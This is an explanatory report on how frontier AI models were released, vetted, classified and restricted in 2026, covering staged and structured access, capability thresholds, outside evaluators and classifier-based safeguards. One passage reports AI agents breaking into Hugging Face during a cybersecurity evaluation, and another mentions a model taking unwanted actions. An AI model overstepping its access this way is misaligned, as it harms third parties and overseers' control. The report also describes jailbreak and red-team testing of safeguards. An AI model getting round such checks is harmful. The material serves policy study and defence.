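# Access control and permission systems for frontier AI releases

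## What it means to release an AI capability

Access control for AI consists of the decisions and technical measures that determine who can use a model, for which tasks and on what terms. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because some of them have abilities that could do serious damage if misused. A model's developer, the company that trains it, usually decides first who gets access. In 2026 the US government also made some of these decisions.

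Many of that year's cases involved the ability to find flaws in software. A flaw that can let an attacker crash or take over a machine is called a vulnerability, and code that uses it to do so is called an exploit. In April, Anthropic announced a programme for defenders. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), an unreleased model named Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw after they learned of it, but an attacker who learned of it first could have used it.

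A dual-use capability can serve both protective and harmful ends. When a user asks a model to find software flaws, the request often doesn't indicate the user's purpose. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it.

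### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they contain its ability to find flaws. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change what it does. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers and users never get a copy. They send requests over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests.

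A developer that hosts a model can put safeguards between users and the model's capabilities. Developers train models to refuse plainly malicious requests, and they run safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering. A jailbreak bypasses these safeguards, for instance with an unusual prompt that the classifier misjudges. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to both.

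### A release is several decisions at once

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access to a model into three parts: the aspect of the model being shared (such as its outputs or weights), the style of access (asking questions, inspecting the internals or training it further), and the group that receives it. A full description of a release must also include the conditions users accept, how long access lasts, and who can end it.

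Anthropic's launch of 9 June 2026 shows that a developer can offer the same model with different safeguards and terms of access. It released one underlying model under two names. Members of the public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's existing cybersecurity partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. No customer received the weights. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. Subscription plans included Fable 5 only until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay by use.

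Anthropic released its flaw-finding model that day but withheld the flaw-finding capability from nearly everyone. The power to withdraw the model was also shared, between Anthropic and the US government. Three days later the government issued an export-control order, and Anthropic switched off both versions for all users.

### Forms of release, from internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study it better, but the developer has less control over the risks. A slightly different ordering, which divides hosted access by who the user is, is more useful for the 2026 releases.

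At the closed end, a developer keeps the model for its own staff. The developer can log every request, retrain the model or shut it down, and outsiders can't check any of this. Solaiman points out that the public may not know such a system exists, and that a developer may cherry-pick the examples it shows.

In a release to named partners, the developer chooses which organisations can use the model. Mythos Preview went to a launch group that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The developer knows which organisation is using the model, can agree the purpose beforehand, and can end the partner's access. It is less sure which individual is using the model, since people share screens and passwords.

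A developer can let anyone apply for access and admit those who pass its verification checks, instead of hand-picking users. OpenAI did this with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it expanded in April 2026 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The developer can still change the terms after admitting users. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026, and accounts without one would return to standard access.

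With general hosted access, anyone can sign up, and the developer relies much more on safeguards because it knows little about most users. It can still change the service for all of them at once. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Users running downloaded copies could have refused that change.

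All three hosted forms have gaps. OpenAI warns that it sees less of a customer's use of the model when the customer has arranged for it to keep no data or reaches the model through another company's platform. Users can also copy a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Revoking a user's access doesn't take back what the model has already produced for them, such as exploit code.

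Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up nearly all control over the model. It cannot see who runs the model or for what, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch. Kembery and colleagues stress that a single misjudged release of this kind creates a risk everywhere and indefinitely. Use is still somewhat limited because ordinary computers cannot run the largest models. Restricting downloads to approved people helps a little, though copies can still spread. When Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, the weights leaked within 12 days.

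People often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) divides these models into fully open ones, whose weights, training data and code are all public, and ones whose developers publish the weights but withhold other components. The weights matter most for misuse because they are enough to run and modify the model.

Each step towards openness adds a very different amount of use or risk, and Kembery and colleagues caution that talk of a spectrum can suggest the amounts are even. A developer can reverse a move from named partners to verified users in an afternoon, but it cannot reverse the publication of weights.

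### GPT-2 and staged release

Developers were debating these choices well before any model could find serious software flaws. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word on the text of 8 million web pages. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI also signed up four research institutions to study the larger models early.

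The steps were meant to produce evidence. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that findings from each smaller model informed the decision on the next. For example, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. OpenAI wrote in November that the small size of the last gain made it more inclined to publish the full model.

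By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that they could build one. OpenAI had expected others to replicate the model and hoped only to gain time for discussion.

OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but this does little to show whether the delay helped. The company had monitored public forums, where well-resourced state groups do not plan their operations, and it would also have found no strong evidence if the model were of little use to criminals. OpenAI's handling of the release drew criticism from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but thought the release strategy could have been much better and objected to hinting at dangers without backing them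 up.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Staged release lets a developer control when people get a model, but once they have it, the developer has no control over how they use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls the GPT-2 approach "selective disclosure" and describes it as a very imprecise way to control use, because the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks.

Shevlane argues that technical know-how does not divide into harmless and harmful parts as neatly as medical records, some of which a developer can release while keeping others private. Users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found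 substitute code online, which gave them the full capability.

A model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy and pass on, and a tool that people can use. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use the tool while keeping the file to themselves, an arrangement he named structured access. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. For example, a security team could have a hosted model search its code for flaws without holding the weights, which the team could retrain to ignore the rules.

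Developers can apply both kinds of control to a model on a user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a secret key. Shevlane considered this difficult and treated hosted access as the standard case. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API in 2020. The company classed uses as permitted, forbidden or decided case by case, monitored customers, and could block those who broke the rules.

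One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which may have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He argued that if "democratising" AI means controlling it collectively, open release can undermine that goal, and that the developer's decisions should be subject to regulation or independent oversight.

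That answer depends on how good the oversight is, and his chapter left most of that oversight to be developed. Four years later, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still classed structured access as a developer's decision about its own interface, and proposed that regulators run the access tiers. Hosting also lets a developer cut off access, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so.

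### One ability in five roles

By 2026 several parties had reason to want control over the release of AI models that could find software flaws. Benchmark scores and a list of repaired vulnerabilities documented this ability as a technical result, but it was also a product and a strategic asset. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, and its June successors at $10 and $50. In April the company cited the ability's strategic importance as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains, the government might have access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

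The ability was a safety concern because of uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what other sources offer. In June it became disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak at issue had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

These roles favour different answers about access. A product earns more with more customers, while worries about uplift favour limiting access to a few users, and treating a model as a strategic asset favours restricting access by country. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that Anthropic went from admitting a handful of organisations to selling a public version in under three months. Later in June, OpenAI moved towards tighter access. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners*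 (2026) reported that the government had individually approved each recipient of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it had limited the preview at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI announces a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI |
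| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives named partners Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI adds access tiers and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders | OpenAI |
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on AI innovation and security | Skadden |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
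| 12 June | The US government applies export controls to both models; Anthropic suspends them for all users | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners | The Next Web |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide | Anthropic |
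| 1 September | OpenAI's passkey requirement for individual trusted users takes effect | Biometric Update |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three access tiers | Anthropic |

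## Testing a capability and deciding how widely to release it

A developer needs to know what a new model can do before it can sensibly choose among these forms of release. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with thresholds in its own safety framework. The threshold determines which safeguards the model needs, and the developer then decides who gets access and on what terms. Every step requires judgement, and the leading developers' frameworks don't cover the same abilities.

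### Measuring the ability

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so evaluators try to test for dangerous abilities before the developer adds safety measures. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three other kinds of test. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks. Safeguard tests check whether protections still work when someone tries to get round them. Propensity tests look for unwanted behaviour by the model, such as deception or sabotage.

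Axios reported in June on an Anthropic capability test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a vulnerability in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The vulnerability was already public, so the test measured how fast the model could turn a known flaw into a working attack, not whether it could have found the flaw. Speed matters because many machines stay exposed between the announcement of a flaw and the day their owners install the fix. But a single timing doesn't show how often the model fails at such tasks, or how long a skilled person would have needed for this one.

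To test biology capabilities, Anthropic had several AI models predict how genetic modifications to an adeno-associated virus (AAV) would affect the assembly of its outer shell. AAVs are used in gene therapy because they can carry therapeutic genes into cells. The candidate modifications came from a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, which had not published them, so the models could not have learned the answers from the scientific literature. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

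Anthropic concluded that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test only weakly supports that conclusion, because shell assembly is, by the company's account, the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and the test involved no laboratory work. The result better supports the narrower claim that a general model can pick up specialist biological skills that nobody set out to teach it. This makes it hard for a developer to draw up a short list of dangerous questions in advance.

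Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because of such abilities and partly because it worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests away from the model. Anthropic's protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and the diversion denied Fable 5's public users much of that help. The company said it had put a fast, safe release ahead of precise safeguards and hoped to narrow the safeguards later.

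### Comparing the result with a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

A model must do much more to be rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The Windows exploit would not count towards the zero-day test because the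 flaw was public.

In *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, Coulton (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was assuming new models could reach its High level for cybersecurity risk. The first model it treated as High in that category was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI called it its most cyber-capable reasoning model to date and noted that models could now work alone for hours or even days on complex tasks.

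GPT-5.6 Sol also got a High rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model. The company based this on a few days of preliminary internal tests and on expert assessments, but had not shown that Astra could do what the definition describes. Treating a model as Critical when nobody can rule it out is a cautious rule, and it will probably apply more often as models improve, because it gets harder to build tests that they clearly fail.

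Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in the version that took effect on 8 July. Two concern chemical and biological weapons:

- A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce or obtain non-novel weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.
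- The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred.

Anthropic's other two thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. None of the four covers cybersecurity, the ability behind the year's most prominent restrictions. Anthropic set its cyber limits on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 based on a more general judgement that the models could do serious damage.

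In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the two weapons thresholds. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The definition is part of the difficulty, because a developer cannot safely test whether a model can stand in for a rare expert across a whole weapons project. It has to infer the answer from parts of the work, such as the shell prediction.

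Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels, meaning points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They include levels for cyberattacks, and according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the company has also added manipulation and misalignment. Manipulation is not among OpenAI's three areas or Anthropic's four thresholds, so a model unusually good at manipulating people could trigger a review at Google DeepMind without crossing a threshold at either of those companies. A model unusually good at hacking could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind and OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

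Much of the wording is also vague, so two careful evaluators could disagree about what "significantly help" means or how many systems count as "many". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and to let outsiders enforce them.

### From a threshold to safeguards and a form of release

Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High capability, its framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical capability needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company relied on refusal training and automated monitors, and it started the Trusted Access for Cyber pilot because those safeguards would hinder legitimate security work.

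An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to end management's power to override the group. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to relate its practices to Californian and EU law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

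For models past the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Past the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, so that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights.

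Anthropic does not promise to meet those industry-wide recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its earlier, stricter policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with the split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

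Thresholds set a minimum level of protection but leave the form of release fairly open. Anthropic released Mythos-class abilities only to partners in April, then to the public in June. The abilities were no less dangerous by then, but the company had become more confident in its classifiers, so the decision to release them publicly depended at least as much on the safeguard tests as on the capability tests.

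### What a release adds to what is already public

A developer can also argue that its model adds little to existing danger. The marginal-risk test compares what the new model would let people do to what they can already do using search engines, open-weight models and competitors' products. If attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding another one mostly inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic made this kind of argument against the June export-control order, pointing to what other public models could do.

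The frameworks also use the test. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had allowed itself to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI's framework requires the company to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's version starts from a collective-action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

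When Anthropic considers the industry's absolute level of risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it requires itself to publish how its models and protections compare with competitors'. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve too.

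The main objection is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 1% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. After 24 releases the chance is nearly 10%, yet each developer could truthfully have argued that its model added little, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Competitors can also cite one another's releases to justify their own. Anthropic defines the test in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but companies could avoid some of those risks by acting together.

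A fixed baseline captures the risk that builds up across successive models. Anthropic uses something like this in its threshold for novel weapons, where it considers what a team would need in, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help from every later model then counts, whoever released it. However, a fixed baseline can lead a developer to restrict a model long after attackers have equally good substitutes. It seems sensible to use both the marginal test, to judge whether a particular restriction would still prevent anything, and the fixed baseline, to track how much danger has built up. Anthropic's policy partly does this by committing the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

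### Review before staff use

A developer's staff usually start using a model well before customers do, and several of OpenAI's problems in 2026 arose at this stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. Long-running models are persistent, which gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks rather than single steps, then restored limited access.

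Astra raised a harder version of the problem because a Critical rating applies during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 it had to do so quickly. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, and monitored every use of the model as an agent.

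These measures slowed OpenAI down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company was also reacting to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Both episodes support the Future of Life Institute's recommendation that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff adopt a model widely.

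In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as those in such industries.

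OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to the public. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model, and it does frontier training without live internet access. For staff use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Misuse by customers becomes a major concern only at the last stage. A model could therefore pass the first review and fail the second, for example if it worked safely in isolation but took unauthorised actions once it had access to company systems.

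Anthropic's policy relies more on disclosure after the fact. If the company determines that a model used internally could pose sabotage or automated-research risks well beyond those it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its periodic risk reports also cover past decisions to deploy such models internally. Staff may have been using a model for weeks before outsiders learn about the risk.

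### What outside testers need and what they get

Developers do most of this testing on their own products, so outside evaluators are an important check, but they can only test what they have access to. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of earlier studies and interviews with AI researchers about the access they needed. Bucknall and Trager found that lack of access frequently limited research, and that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They recommended a "research API" that would apply Shevlane's structured access to researchers, giving them enough access for their work without spreading dangerous capabilities.

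Hurel and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers, plus basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and can let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access extends to the weights, the training data and the developer's own findings. A black-box tester can try only a limited number of prompts and may misread why the model responded as it did. Grey-box access makes it easier to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, which is important if the evaluator is trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

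Deeper access also creates more security risks. The RUSI paper presents an access–risk matrix that rates the severity of seven risks for each of six types of access, from simple prompting to the computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts its purpose. The ratings help a developer and an evaluator choose precautions such as time limits. They are indicative, and are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier labs. Google supported the project. The ratings don't measure how often evaluators leak anything, but they give the two sides something more specific to negotiate over than a general worry about security.

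That negotiation is necessary because the rules leave important details undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but it does not define sufficient access.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has obtained some of the deepest access so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report. Its evidence included five passages missing from the public version,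 a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it also decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

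Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that power can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

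So METR probably knew more than it had in the spring, while the public saw less of the evidence for its conclusions. This is partly because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research. An assessment of biological or cyber misuse might need fewer commercial redactions, but it would raise other security concerns. Either way, readers have to trust much of what the assessor concludes. They also can't substitute their own judgement for the missing evidence, because METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

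OpenAI made similar arrangements with four organisations in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. Each works within an agreed scope on questions about alignment, safeguards or monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a good deal if OpenAI released the model in the meantime.

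A related weakness of Anthropic's formal external review is that the board can reach its view on a risk report before the review is finished. Anthropic must commission a review when the report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers see the report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the review before the board reaches its view, and may require this later.

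Outside testers need more than access to produce useful results. Irene Solaiman, who devised the gradient of release options and is now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that their results are hard to compare if they use inconsistent methods, EconoTimes reported. She added that someone who tests only the model can miss the effect of the surrounding software, which might let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Reproducing a test may also require the weights, which developers are especially reluctant to share. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

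## Offering one model with and without safeguards

When tests find a dangerous ability in a model, the developer can withhold that ability and still release the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 by releasing one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026) confirms that the two share weights, so a request that raises no concern gets essentially the same answer from either.

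Since September, the Mythos model has also powered Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining a vetting programme. They can use the model's flaw-finding only through the product's fixed functions, which are harder to turn against someone else than direct access to the model.

### How a request moves through Fable

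If a programmer asks Fable to write an exploit for a flaw in some code, classifiers check the request before Fable can answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can trigger them. They also check Fable's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

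If a classifier flags the request, the app runs it again on one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. In June this was always Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which can trigger the classifier again because the flagged text is still there. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Businesses that use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a signal that the model has stopped.

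Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback also limits an attacker to what Opus 4.8 can do. That was a real limit in June, because Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. But the fallback model must then be safe too. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the September version, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

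### What the classifiers cover

At launch Anthropic named three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation is probably the hardest of these to recognise from a single request, because a question meant to copy a model's abilities can look ordinary. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, so Anthropic tries to identify requests that belong to a larger attempt. It now blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

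The system card listed a fourth area, the development of frontier language models. Anthropic was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who lacked matching safeguards. It originally planned to intervene in these requests without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording, under which Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than switch to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

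By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. Users who get worse answers without being told may rely on poor work, and they have no way to report a mistake by the classifier. The argument for hiding a safeguard is that a notice lets attackers see which attempts have failed.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers have to separate several kinds of work that use similar techniques. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains them to tell apart:

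| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding malware from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
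| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing fixes; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The rule on finding flaws is awkward to apply. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that only it could find, but let it find others. The set of flaws that only Fable 5 can find changes whenever another company releases a better model, and the classifier often has to judge a request before anyone knows which flaws the code contains.

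Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin helps against minor jailbreaks because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that are unlikely to do harm. With a larger margin, ordinary users also get their answers from Opus more often.

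### How the classifiers did in tests

Anthropic first ran cyber evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests without falling back to another model. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud storage company Box, highlights the results. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test involving vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, another cyber benchmark. Fable 5 scored zero on both. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests, so the zeros only show that the classifiers recognise undisguised cyber work. With the fallback on, a user would get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8.

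Other tests did involve attempts to get past the safeguards:

- An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. It complied with none of them, whether or not the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
- Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart or go back when blocked. Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple ones, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex, realistic tasks.
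- An external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for problems they find, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.
- Specialist testing organisations had not found a universal jailbreak for long tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window.

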